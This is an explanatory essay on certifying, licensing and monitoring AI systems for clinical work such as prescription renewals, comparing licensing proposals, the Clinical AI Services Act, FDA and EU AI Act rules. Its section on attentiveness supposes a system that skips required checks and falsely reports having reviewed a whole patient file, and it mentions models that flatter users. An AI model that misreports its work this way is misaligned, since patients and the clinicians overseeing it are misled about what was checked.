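# Certifying AI systems for high-stakes work and monitoring them once deployed

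## What it means to certify an AI system for a role

When a responsible body certifies an AI system for a role, it attests before deployment that the system meets set criteria for a stated kind of work, such as reading scans or renewing prescriptions. Some physicians, companies and legislators want to go further and license AI systems for clinical roles, roughly as states license doctors. Both certification and licensing rely on test results to predict how a system will perform at work, and most of the difficulty lies in that prediction.

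In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer gives its system 500 prescription renewals to decide, the same kind of task as in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals. A panel of doctors finds 490 of the answers right and passes the system. A clinic then connects it to the request queue, and it handles 20,000 requests over the next year. Nearly all are routine, with the same drug, the same dose and a recent blood test on file, but perhaps 400 are not. One patient takes eleven medicines from three prescribers, and another's kidney result is in a scanned letter forty pages into the record. Given that the system passed, what can the clinic reasonably expect across the 20,000 requests, and what can those 400 patients reasonably expect?

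### Certificate, licence, accreditation, credentialing

The usual definition of certification, which comes from industry, is a "third-party attestation" about a product, process, system or person. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) takes this wording from the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which requires a third party to be independent of whoever provides the thing being assessed and to have no interest in it as a user. A developer that publishes its own benchmark scores is doing first-party assessment, as is one that hires an outside consultant but controls the consultant's work. A hospital that tests a product it might buy is a second party. In the renewal case, whether the panel of doctors counts as a third party therefore depends largely on who controls it.

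A licence is legal permission to do a kind of work. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, describes licensing as certification that the law requires before release. That description covers initial approval but leaves out most of what medical licensing involves. According to *About Physician Licensure*, from the federation of US state medical boards (FSMB), a candidate needs a medical degree, at least a year of postgraduate training and a pass in a national examination. Doctors must then renew the licence, usually every year or two, and the board can investigate complaints and discipline them in between. The licence is also very broad, covering "the general, undifferentiated practice of medicine" with no mention of specialty. Board certification is separate and voluntary, and attests proficiency in one specialty, as Price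 explains in *Clarifying the Difference Between Medical Licensure and Board Certification*.

Accreditation is approval of the certifier. It is needed because a certifier that competes for customers has a reason to be lenient. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a blog series from a UK government unit, warns of a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers issue certificates to products that do not comply, which also damages trust in valid ones. Its remedy includes removing poor certifiers from the scheme, but it notes that very strict accreditation requirements would keep out new firms with better methods. In medicine, the term is used slightly more broadly, for approval of the schools and residency programmes that vouch for a candidate.

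Credentialing is an employer's check that a licensed person may do particular work. Hospitals split it into two steps. AAFP, the American family doctors' association, defines credentialing in the narrow sense as verifying a physician's education, training, experience and licence, and privileging as then authorising a specific scope of practice at that organisation. StatPearls' *Credentialing*, a clinical reference article, illustrates why the second step exists. A general surgeon calls the operating room at night, wanting to repair an abdominal aortic aneurysm, which is normally a vascular surgeon's job. A licence alone doesn't establish that the surgeon may do the repair, so the nurse checks whether the hospital has granted the surgeon privileges for that procedure.

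An AI system could hold any of these without the others. Even if the panel's pass is a sound certificate from an accredited body, the state might not permit the system to renew prescriptions, and this clinic might still have to decide whether to let it renew blood thinners for patients over eighty. Clinical licensing proposals differ a lot in how many of the layers they copy.

### Competence and performance

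Medical educators have argued for decades about what a test result says about a doctor's work, and most of them argue in terms that George Miller supplied. Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, arranged assessment as a pyramid with four levels: knows, knows how, shows how, does. His starting point, as *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016) recounts, was that no single method of assessment could capture medical practice. Each level needs its own. The same levels sort the evidence on AI systems fairly well:

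| Level | Assessing a doctor | Assessing an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Multiple-choice paper on basic science | Question-answering benchmark |
| Knows how | Written case: interpret the findings, propose a plan | Benchmark of written cases with all the facts on the page |
| Shows how | Consultation with an actor who plays a patient | Simulated clinic in which the system must ask, order tests and decide |
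| Does | Audit of records, patient outcomes, covert observation | Records and outcomes of real requests, including a supervised pilot |

Competence is what a person or system can do under test conditions, and performance is what they do in actual work. Competence covers the lower three of Miller's levels. Miller himself used "performance" for the third level, "shows how", which often causes confusion, but later researchers mostly keep the word for the top level, "does". Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991), in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, made the same distinction and pointed out that licensing examinations assume that competence predicts performance. They found no evidence at the time that it does.

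Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, called it a "sensible but still unproved assumption" that watching real practice tells more about routine performance than a test does. Real practice is also hard to score. Patients' outcomes depend on the whole team, some patients are sicker than others, doctors see different mixes of cases, and a fair estimate needs a lot of patients. An AI system that handles thousands of renewals makes it easier to gather enough cases for common requests, but hardly helps with rare ones. It also makes it harder to tell who was responsible for an outcome, since a good outcome in a pilot may be due to the doctor who checked the system's answer.

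Most of the published evidence on medical AI sits low on the pyramid. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 benchmarks for language models and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as practice-based and 3 as hybrids. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice-based ones. Because the benchmarks differ in content and scoring, the gap between these ranges doesn't measure how much performance drops from knowledge to practice. The models are also old, since the review's search ended in August 2025. Practice-based benchmarks don't necessarily test real clinical work. HealthBench, one of the 15, consists of 5,000 simulated conversations, which puts it at the "shows how" level. The paper cites an earlier review of 761 evaluation studies, only 5% of which used data from real patient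 care.

*AgentClinic* offers a cleaner comparison because it holds the questions fixed and changes the format. This simulated clinic took problems from a standard medical exam set and made models work through them step by step, questioning a patient and ordering tests. Diagnostic accuracy could fall to below a tenth of what the same models scored on the original questions. The models were of the Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 generation, so the figure should not be read as current, but it shows that performance at two levels of the pyramid can differ greatly even when the medical content is identical. Part of the gap may come from how answers are scored. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* argues that scoring each question separately can overstate how often a model gets a whole case right.

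Another reason to be wary of treating an AI system's exam pass like a person's is that doctors also go through residency, where they see what their treatments do to patients. *Position* (2026), a paper on how developers train medical AI, observes that this experience is essentially absent for current models, which learn mostly from publications, guidelines and other text. A doctor's exam result is one piece of evidence alongside years of supervised work, whereas the renewal system's result may be nearly all the evidence there is.

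### Attentiveness

A system can know that a drug needs a recent kidney test, look for the test whenever an examiner asks, and still fail to look on request 11,306. Attentiveness is the name for what is missing there: applying the competence one has to every case and every step, throughout the work. The word describes behaviour and implies nothing about experience. In the renewal queue, lapses would look like this:

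- The system skips a check that the protocol requires.
- It drops an instruction, such as "refer anyone with a new heart drug", that it followed earlier in the same record.
- It reports that it has reviewed the whole file when it stopped at page twenty.
- It treats two patients with the same relevant facts differently.

Each of these counts as a lapse in attentiveness only if the system can do the step. If it cannot read scanned letters at all, missing the kidney result shows incompetence, which an ordinary test should reveal.

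The distinction applies to people too. Rethans and colleagues sent actors with four standard complaints to general practitioners' surgeries, where they went undetected, and later had the same doctors see the same cases in an examination room. In the examination, the doctors took 72% of the actions that national guidelines made obligatory, compared with 55% in their surgeries. They evidently knew how to do many of the things they left out. But some omissions were reasonable. The score was lowest, at 34%, for a diabetes check-up, which the doctors explained they would normally spread over several visits. Anyone who scores an AI system for skipped checks faces the same problem of telling a skipped step from a deferred one.

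The closest clinical evidence for AI systems comes from work by Hager and colleagues, which the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* summarises. They tested language models on 2,400 real patient cases in a simulated setting. The models failed to follow guidelines, and their results were sensitive to the amount and order of the information they received. Reordering the facts doesn't change the patient's condition, so if the diagnosis changes, identical cases are being treated differently. The review adds that newer models are better at listing possible diagnoses. Its summary doesn't show how many of the guideline failures were lapses and how many occurred because the models were unable to do the task.

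Engineers also use the word "attention" for an operation in transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. The operation computes how much each piece of the input should influence the processing of each other piece. It runs whether or not the system later skips a check, so its name is not evidence that the system is attentive.

### Model, deployed system, workplace

The object of the certificate matters as much as the test. A developer could seek a certificate for a model, meaning the trained network alone, or for a deployed system, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, software and the hardware that runs it. The certificate could also cover that system in one clinic, with that clinic's records, patients and staff. ISO/IEC's vocabulary allows any of these, since the object of an assessment can be a product, a system, an organisation or a combination.

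Certifying the model alone seems inadequate, because the same model can perform very differently with different tools. In *AgentClinic*, giving Llama 3 a notebook to keep notes between cases improved its results by up to 92% in relative terms. A badly designed tool, or a record viewer that cuts off long files, could presumably do comparable harm, and the model's certificate would still apply.

There is more disagreement about how far a result from one workplace applies to another. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) describe clinical competence along eight dimensions, including the condition, the phase of care, the setting, the task and the AI's authority. These combine in billions of ways, and they argue that validation in one combination provides "minimal evidence" for performance in another.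 They point to radiology, where fewer than 6% of models in the analyses they cite kept their original performance when researchers tested them on outside data. The area under the curve, which measures how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it, fell by 8% on average.

Taken literally, the principle would require billions of validations, which nobody can run. An 8% average loss also suggests that much of a system's performance usually carries over. The number of combinations doesn't measure how similar neighbouring ones are, and a system that renews one statin correctly will probably renew another correctly. The argument does establish that a certificate needs to state its scope of practice, meaning the tasks, cases and degree of independence it covers, and that anyone who extends that scope needs some evidence to justify it.

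Narrow certificates can go out of date quickly because a vendor can replace the model behind a product overnight. A doctor, by contrast, is still the same doctor after moving to a new hospital. RTAU notes, from experience in cybersecurity, that it is difficult to certify a product that keeps changing, and that the more detailed a certificate is, the shorter it may remain valid. A certificate for one model version, with specific instructions, in a specific clinic, would be very informative, but only until the next update.

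### Three claims a certificate might support

Suppose the certificate names the right object and scope. It could still mean very different things to the people who rely on it.

At its most ambitious, certification would guarantee that the system will handle every request within its scope correctly. The score of 490 out of 500 already rules that out. Even a perfect score would not establish it, because request 501 can differ from all the others. Medical boards don't guarantee this much for people; if they did, they would not need renewals and disciplinary hearings. ISO/IEC's definitions also stop short of such a guarantee. Verification confirms the "truthfulness" of a claim about results that already exist, such as the test score. Validation confirms only the "plausibility" of a claim about an intended future use, such as handling next year's 20,000 requests.

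A bounded failure rate is a weaker but more useful claim. For example, a certifier might claim with 95% confidence that the system will get no more than 4% of requests wrong, if they are like those in the test. For the clinic, that means up to 800 bad renewals in the year, and it can decide whether that is acceptable. But the claim holds only for requests like those in the test, and an average can hide which kinds of cases fail. Hard cases make up 2% of the clinic's queue. If the test had the same mix, ten of its 500 cases were hard, and a system that failed every hard case and got everything else right would score exactly 490. At that same 2% failure rate in use, it would fail all 400 of the patients who most needed care.

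The least demanding claim is that passing the test justifies a supervised start. Medicine has long started doctors this way. State boards issue training permits that let residents work within a supervised programme, and StatPearls describes hospitals that have an experienced colleague observe a new vascular surgeon's first 5 to 15 cases. *Entrustment Decision Making* (Ten Cate, Carraccio and colleagues, 2021) adds a fifth level, "trusted", to the top of Miller's pyramid of clinical competence. Educators reduce supervision in steps, from direct to indirect to none. Before the last step, they must have watched the learner do the job well, and they must also judge that the learner will cope with the unexpected and accept the remaining risk.

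In a supervised start for the renewal system, a doctor might first approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then review every renewal afterwards, and later review only a sample. A test score of 490 could reasonably justify the first stage, but moving to the second also requires evidence from the system's work. Supervision also depends on the doctor catching the errors. StatPearls recommends that hospitals decide in advance whether a surgeon who fails the observed cases loses the privilege or may only assist, and for how long. A clinic that starts an AI system under supervision needs to make similar decisions before the first request arrives.

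## Proposals and rules for licensing AI systems

US physicians have published two fairly detailed schemes for licensing clinical AI, and a think tank has drafted a third as a bill that any state could adopt. None is law. In June 2026, neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. Utah is testing AI prescription renewals under a temporary waiver, but a doctor still approves every renewal. Existing binding rules mostly treat medical AI as a product, like a pacemaker.

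### An AI residency

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue for licensing generative AI because device regulation fits it badly. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying lung lesions, but a generative model can interpret lab results, dose antibiotics and answer patients' questions. One company may build the model, another fine-tune it and a third add plug-ins, which leaves nobody clearly accountable for what reaches the patient.

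Their alternative borrows from the way states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who work with varying degrees of supervision. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lays out the parallels. The prescription-renewal system would go through roughly these steps:

1. The developer submits it to "AI national board examinations", technical tests of each competence the licence is to cover. The FDA could run this stage, which would spare developers from applying to 50 states.
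2. Nationally accredited "implementation centers", health systems with AI expertise, pilot it under supervision. This is the residency.
3. The licensing authority issues a licence that lists the permitted functions, the patients and the degree of autonomy, with guidance on how a clinician should supervise each function.
4. The AI governance committee at each hospital decides which of those functions to allow there. It might allow renewals of statins but not of blood thinners.
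5. Every year the system faces updated benchmarks, and the board reviews measures of its clinical performance.

Ideally, a new federal digital licensing board would oversee all of this. Otherwise, state medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline, and a federal body could make their standards consistent.

A hospital could switch the system off for missing a local quality threshold. The board, acting on complaints, could put the system on probation, require a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke its licence, and would record the action in a public database. The summary gives no failure rate that would trigger any of these steps, so their use would depend heavily on whoever sets the thresholds.

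Under a restricted licence, or for higher-risk functions, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable. The developer becomes liable as the system gains independence, for example in lower-risk work. A doctor who approves every renewal would therefore be liable for the kidney result on page forty that the developer's software missed. The developer would also have a financial reason to keep a doctor's approval on each decision long after the doctor had stopped catching many errors. In the journal's accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) regard liability as unresolved and question whether a body like a medical board could acquire enough expertise in AI.

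According to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025), the licence would go to the base model. Licensing only the base model would be a poor choice, since instructions and tools can change a model's results so much. The hospital's committee is therefore supposed to vet the system on site. A teaching hospital can probably do that, but a two-doctor clinic is unlikely to have such a committee, so the base model's licence would be almost the only check there.

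### A licence to act without review of each case

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published the second proposal in JAMA in April 2026. It concerns systems that make decisions about care "without per-case clinician review", a definition from the paper's opening that Hodges (2026) reprints in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. They start from the shortage of doctors. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman argues that AI which assists clinicians can only help existing clinicians do more, and so can't close a shortfall of tens of thousands of doctors. He says only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision would add capacity.

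His example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI system first has to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. It then works in the clinic under supervision, while clinicians review its decisions on a set number of patients. If it does well enough, it gets a licence for a defined scope in that setting, lasting a year or two. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe without a clinician, and it refers anything serious to a human.

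Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department, funded by developers' fees, to certify systems against a common standard. Its certification would bind the states, which would keep control of scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Bergman puts "real responsibility" on the institution that deploys the system, which would have to validate it on its own patients, measure outcomes, report adverse events and retire tools when necessary. The clearest way for a system to lose its licence is for the office not to renew it, but he doesn't explain in the interview what failure rate would lead to that loss, or how courts should divide damages between the institution and the developer.

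The exam's passing standard is higher for AI systems than for people, since half of human test-takers score below the median, but it may still exclude very few systems. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, writes that a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because models that excel at test questions can still make things up, flatter the user or vary unpredictably in practice. His scheme includes board examinations for AI, so he presumably wants exams that test for those failures.

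Both schemes therefore depend heavily on the supervised period. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 renewals and 2% were hard cases, as in the clinic's queue, they would see about 20 of them. In Bergman's example, a centre without physicians has nobody on site to review the cases. Remote reviewers could do it, but they would have to come from the same short supply of physicians.

Some people doubt that supervision helps at all. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes another JAMA viewpoint, from August 2026, which predicts that AI alone will probably provide better care in cognitive tasks than doctors will, whether or not the doctors use AI. If so, a doctor who overrules the system would often make care worse. The prediction may be right, but its authors include a venture capitalist and the head of a health company. A regulator would need evidence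 about the particular system before letting it work without a doctor's supervision.

### The Clinical AI Services Act

Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill from a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. ALEC, a group that circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted largely the same text as a discussion draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed. The following paragraphs describe the main provisions of version 2.0. A physician's critique, Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), indicates that version 2.1, from September, keeps them.

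The Act licenses a company as a new kind of healthcare provider. Whether the company needs a licence depends on how independently its AI acts and how serious the patient's condition is. Informational AI supplies data without suggesting any action, and advisory AI suggests options. Supervised autonomous AI carries out clinical actions while a licensed human can intervene, and fully autonomous AI acts without human review of each case. A grid from the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act*, a shorter memo on the bill, combines these levels with the condition:

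| Condition | Informational | Advisory | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No licence | No licence | Licence only if it orders tests, drugs or devices | Licence |
| Chronic or non-critical | No licence | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Critical or time-sensitive | No licence | Licence if it substitutes for clinical judgement | Licence | Licence |

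The renewal system would need a licence at one of the two autonomous levels. It could then order any prescription drug within its approved scope except controlled substances. The condition category depends on what could reasonably have been known at the time, not on the later diagnosis. This is fair to the company, but an advisory system that reasonably mistakes an emergency for something minor may have needed no licence.

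A state official, the Division Director, publishes benchmarks, which must require results at least as good as those of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty. Applicants also need a medical director, malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and a plan for winding down. The Director has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the application needs ethical review. If the Director misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence, valid for up to 90 days, if it swears that it meets the minimum requirements.

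Ordinary provisional licences last two years, though a company can apply to convert early. During that time the Director can restrict the scope, cap the number of patients, limit the area and require physicians to review a set number of cases. The patient and area limits don't apply to consenting patients whom a physician refers and who have, for instance, several chronic conditions, a terminal illness or no timely access to a human clinician. A patient on eleven medicines would probably qualify. The limits are meant to reduce harm while the system is still being evaluated, but they would exempt many of the hardest cases unless the Director also restricted the scope or required review.

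The governor appoints a nine-member advisory board, which recommends how to handle licences, and the Director decides. As an exception, any general rule that materially restricts what licensed companies may do, or that creates a new barrier to entry, needs six of the board's nine votes. It also needs written findings that substantial evidence shows a safety risk and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. Four members must be licensed health professionals, one represents the public, and four have expertise in fields such as AI, ethics or health administration. The health professionals and the public member therefore cannot pass such a rule without the vote of at least one of the other four.

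The Cicero Institute defends the two-thirds rule as protection against "professional turf wars". Nonalgorithmic argues that the Act's damages cap, two-thirds rule and insurance mandates serve the economic interests of AI companies. The Spokesman-Review reports that Lonsdale is also a main funder of Certuma, a company that wants to sell an independent AI physician. Doctors also gain from keeping competitors out, so neither side's interests settle whether the rule is justified. The larger problem is that tightening a restriction needs six votes while loosening one doesn't, and much of the evidence about risks will arrive only after systems are in use. The Director can, however, suspend or revoke one company's licence without the board's approval.

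The grounds for suspension or revocation include failing to meet the standard of care, breaking the Act's rules, and data that show "model drift" or worse safety outcomes. Companies must report adverse events and file annual performance reports. They also owe patients a professional duty and face civil liability. For companies in the provisional programme that comply with the Act, the state caps damages for pain and similar harms, except in cases such as gross negligence. The medical director doesn't become liable for the AI's outputs merely by holding the post. In Iowa, a physicians' group that wanted a trained human as a safety check lobbied against the bill for that reason, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026).

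### One licence or fifty

AI health companies are lobbying federal officials for a single national licensing pathway, arguing that state-by-state approval slows innovation, according to GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. They have a point about the number of rules. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, counts more than 280 health-related AI bills in the first half of 2026, and by the end of July 33 had become law across 22 states. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that at least five states restricted AI in mental health care in 2026, generally by requiring a licensed human to provide the therapy. The same service could therefore be legal in one state and illegal in another.

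The companies also argue that AI gives more people access to care. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an emergency physician who had joined an AI company argues that most Americans who turn to AI are choosing between AI and no care, because doctors are scarce or expensive. This is a good reason to count delay as a harm, but it doesn't show that a given system is better than no care. Some patients would also be harmed more by a wrong prescription renewal than by a late one.

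Bergman and Bressman, physicians who have proposed licensing AI systems, also want national standards, but with conditions. Bergman would let federal certification override state law only if Congress sets a real performance standard, and he notes that an executive order can't do this. Bressman objects to how companies now define their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator and promise to study performance later. If a national licence were issued on those terms, a lenient decision would apply in every state at once.

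The Clinical AI Services Act could produce something close to a national licence without an act of Congress. A state that adopts it must license a company that already holds an unrestricted licence for similar services in another state, and must generally waive the provisional period. The Director can refuse if the other state's rules are "materially less protective" or the company isn't in good standing. Companies would have a reason to apply first in whichever state grants licences fastest.

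It is unclear whether federal law lets an AI system practise medicine with only a state licence. Cicero argues that a licensed AI service is a matter for the state, because states regulate the practice of medicine while the FDA regulates products. But SAN's *Paging Dr. Algorithm* notes that federal law generally requires licensed practitioners to dispense prescription drugs, and Bressman argues that Utah's system meets the FDA's own definition of a device. A bill described in ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) would let AI count as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA approved it. The bill was still in committee as of April 2026.

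### Product rules in the United States and Europe

In the US, software that counts as a medical device generally needs FDA authorisation before anyone can sell it, unless it is low-risk enough to be exempt. For most AI devices this has meant showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under guidance that the FDA updated in January 2026, a clinical tool that gives advice, such as a warning about drug interactions, is not a device and needs no authorisation if it lets a doctor independently review the basis for that advice. This exemption assumes that a doctor is involved, so a system that renews prescriptions on its own wouldn't qualify, according to the Los Angeles Times piece. By April 2026 the FDA had not authorised any generative model, according to Bressman.

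Since 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the intended use stays the same. Critics often argue that device review suits only static products, as an opinion piece in STAT News (2026) does, but this is somewhat unfair given these plans.

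For the renewal system, a plan might cover updates that let it read new laboratory report formats, with a fixed set of cases that every update must pass. A plan for a supplier replacing the underlying language model would be much harder to write, because the manufacturer can't describe the change in advance. The critics' stronger objection is that a device review measures performance on a finite set of tasks, which a general model doesn't have.

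After authorisation, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA can order recalls of dangerous devices. A draft Senate bill, described in ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, would let the FDA evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis. In August 2026, the agency also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI.

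The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, would probably classify the renewal system as high-risk, because EU law generally treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device that needs outside review. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before they go on the market. For a medical device, a notified body, which is an independent assessor that national authorities designate, does this as part of the ordinary device assessment. It would check the developer's risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and provision for human oversight. For most other high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the developer does the assessment itself.

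A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the developer specified beforehand don't count as substantial, much like those in the American change plan. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system, or adapts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use, takes on the original developer's duties. This partly addresses Bressman and colleagues' worry about products with several makers.

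The Act also requires developers to run post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life. Organisations that use a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and national authorities can order its correction, withdrawal or recall. None of these high-risk duties applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Europe's separate medical-device rules are already in force.

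### Copies, versions and sanctions

The analogy with a doctor's licence fails in several ways, first because developers can copy software. Suppose 100 clinics each employ one doctor, and each doctor independently has a 1% chance of misunderstanding how a certain drug affects the kidneys. On average, one clinic has the problem, and it is practically impossible for all 100 to have it. If the clinics instead all use one AI system, and that system has a 1% chance of the same flaw, the average is still one clinic, but there is a 99% chance that none has the problem and a 1% chance that all do. Real doctors aren't fully independent, because they share textbooks and guidelines, but they differ from one another far more than copies of an AI system do.

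Defenders of licensing can reply that a shared flaw is also easier to find and fix, because a hundred clinics produce evidence of it at once and one patch corrects every copy. This is true if somebody pools the evidence, which is a reason to want something like Bressman and colleagues' public database. Caps on patient numbers also help by limiting how many people the first mistakes can affect. Insurance is more difficult, because the Act's example of adequate cover is $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total, which three claims at the limit would exhaust. The Act does require cover to reflect the number of patients, but for a widely used system that requirement would have to raise cover well above the example.

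Updates cause a different problem, since the model in use may no longer be the one that passed the exam. Change plans and the EU's substantial-modification rule deal with this reasonably well when the developer controls the whole product. Annual retesting is weaker, since a February update could be in use until the following January without being tested. Bergman proposes regulating the system as deployed in a particular place, because he thinks clinical risk arises there rather than in the model.

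To make versions traceable, the Act requires a company to keep an unalterable snapshot of every version for two years, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its instructions, so that an auditor can replay the decision about a given patient. But the requirement covers only components that the company can access, and it expressly exempts general-purpose language models that belong to someone else. A company that rents its model from a large developer would therefore have snapshots of the rest of its system but not of the model, which does most of the reasoning.

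The most common objection is that nobody can discipline software. Nonalgorithmic points out that a physician's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, punish and ask for an explanation. The Act's licence binds a company, but software makes the decision, and the one physician involved has legal protection. *Beyond the Exam* argues more generally that exams measure only whether a system performs like a physician, not whether it is accountable like one. It would reserve some decisions for humans however capable AI becomes.

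Professional discipline removes dangerous practitioners and deters careless ones. Removal works very well on software, because a single order can stop every copy, but deterrence has to work on the company instead. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* summarises a proposal that would leave the algorithm unlicensed and require the organisations that build and deploy it to test its accuracy, keep records, provide human oversight and pay for foreseeable harm.

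The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, takes a related view. Its October 2026 framework uses "licensure" only for permission to perform a defined clinical function, which it distinguishes from a licence to practise medicine. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, explains that the AMA would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. That rule would serve doctors' own interests, but it would also put the cost on the party that can fix the product.

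Companies can use contracts to avoid liability under current law. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Any scheme that relies on deterring companies would need to stop them from avoiding responsibility this way.

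Revoking a system's licence can also leave patients without care. When a board suspends one doctor, colleagues can usually take over the patients, but there may be no one to do so if a regulator suspends the only system at Bergman's rural centre. The Act requires a continuity plan and the transfer of patient data within 72 hours, but patients would still need someone to renew their prescriptions. A regulator may therefore hesitate to use the power at all, especially when many clinics depend on the system.

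### Licensing the engineers

If sanctions work best on people, one option is to license the people who build AI systems, as Sharma proposes in a 2025 article in the Washington University Law Review. AI engineers would need a licence to build commercial products, and getting one would require standardised training and a competence test. They would have to follow the profession's own technical and ethical standards, and professional tribunals could discipline them for malpractice. An engineer whose employer wanted to skip a safety test could refuse on the grounds that they might lose their licence.

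Her main example is the several hundred AI tools that developers built in the first months of COVID-19 to diagnose patients and predict the spread of the disease. Later evaluations found that the developers had made basic errors in training and testing the tools, and that none was ready for real patients, although some hospitals were already using them. Professional standards could plausibly have prevented many of these errors, since a competent reviewer can tell when a tool was tested badly.

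The proposal is less convincing for failures that nobody knows how to prevent. Malpractice requires a standard of care, and Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that AI engineers agree enough on good practice to set one. Sharma replies that this is why the field should professionalise, since institutions would force it to develop standards. Medicine partly developed that way. But she accepts that developers can't tell exactly how a finished system reaches its decisions. A tribunal could punish an engineer who used bad test data, but would struggle to decide who was at fault when a carefully built system skipped one kidney check in 11,000.

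An engineer's licence also gives the clinic no estimate of how often the renewal system fails. Licensing would work better alongside testing than in place of it, just as a bridge still needs inspecting even if its structural engineer is licensed.

### What each scheme checks

| Scheme | Before deployment | After deployment | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Tests of each competence, then a supervised pilot in accredited centres | Annual benchmarks, clinical performance reports, complaints, local quality measures | Licensing board everywhere; each hospital on its own site |
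| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Human licensing exams at or above the median, then reviewed cases in the clinic | Ongoing monitoring, local outcome measures, renewal every one or two years | Federal office, by refusing renewal; the deploying institution; states through enforcement |
| Clinical AI Services Act | State benchmarks, insurance, bond and a medical director; a sworn statement is enough if the state misses its deadline | Two-year provisional period, annual reports, adverse-event reports, version snapshots | Division Director, subject to court review |
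| FDA device rules | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, often through equivalence to an existing device; any plan for later changes | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions; new review for significant changes outside the plan | FDA, through recalls and other enforcement; the manufacturer |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices (from August 2028) | Conformity assessment by a notified body | Developer's monitoring; new assessment after a substantial modification | National authorities; the developer; the organisation using the system |
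| Licensed engineers (Sharma) | Training and competence of the engineers; compliance with professional standards | Malpractice complaints against engineers | Tribunals can discipline the engineer; stopping the system depends on other law |

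## Studies of licensed human professionals

The licensing proposals treat passing an exam as evidence about later work. Researchers have compared doctors' exam scores with later complaints, patient deaths and readmissions, and found that the scores do predict performance, but only weakly. Two further assumptions are less well supported: that a doctor competent at thirty is still competent at fifty, and that a competent person stays attentive through a long shift.

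### Examination scores and later work

Canada added a practical examination to its written tests for doctors in the early 1990s. Candidates hold 20 short consultations with actors who play patients, and physicians score the candidates against checklists. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) covered all 3,424 doctors who took the examination between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. It counted patients' complaints to the medical regulators until March 2005. The regulators upheld 696 complaints after investigation, and about one doctor in six had at least one upheld complaint.

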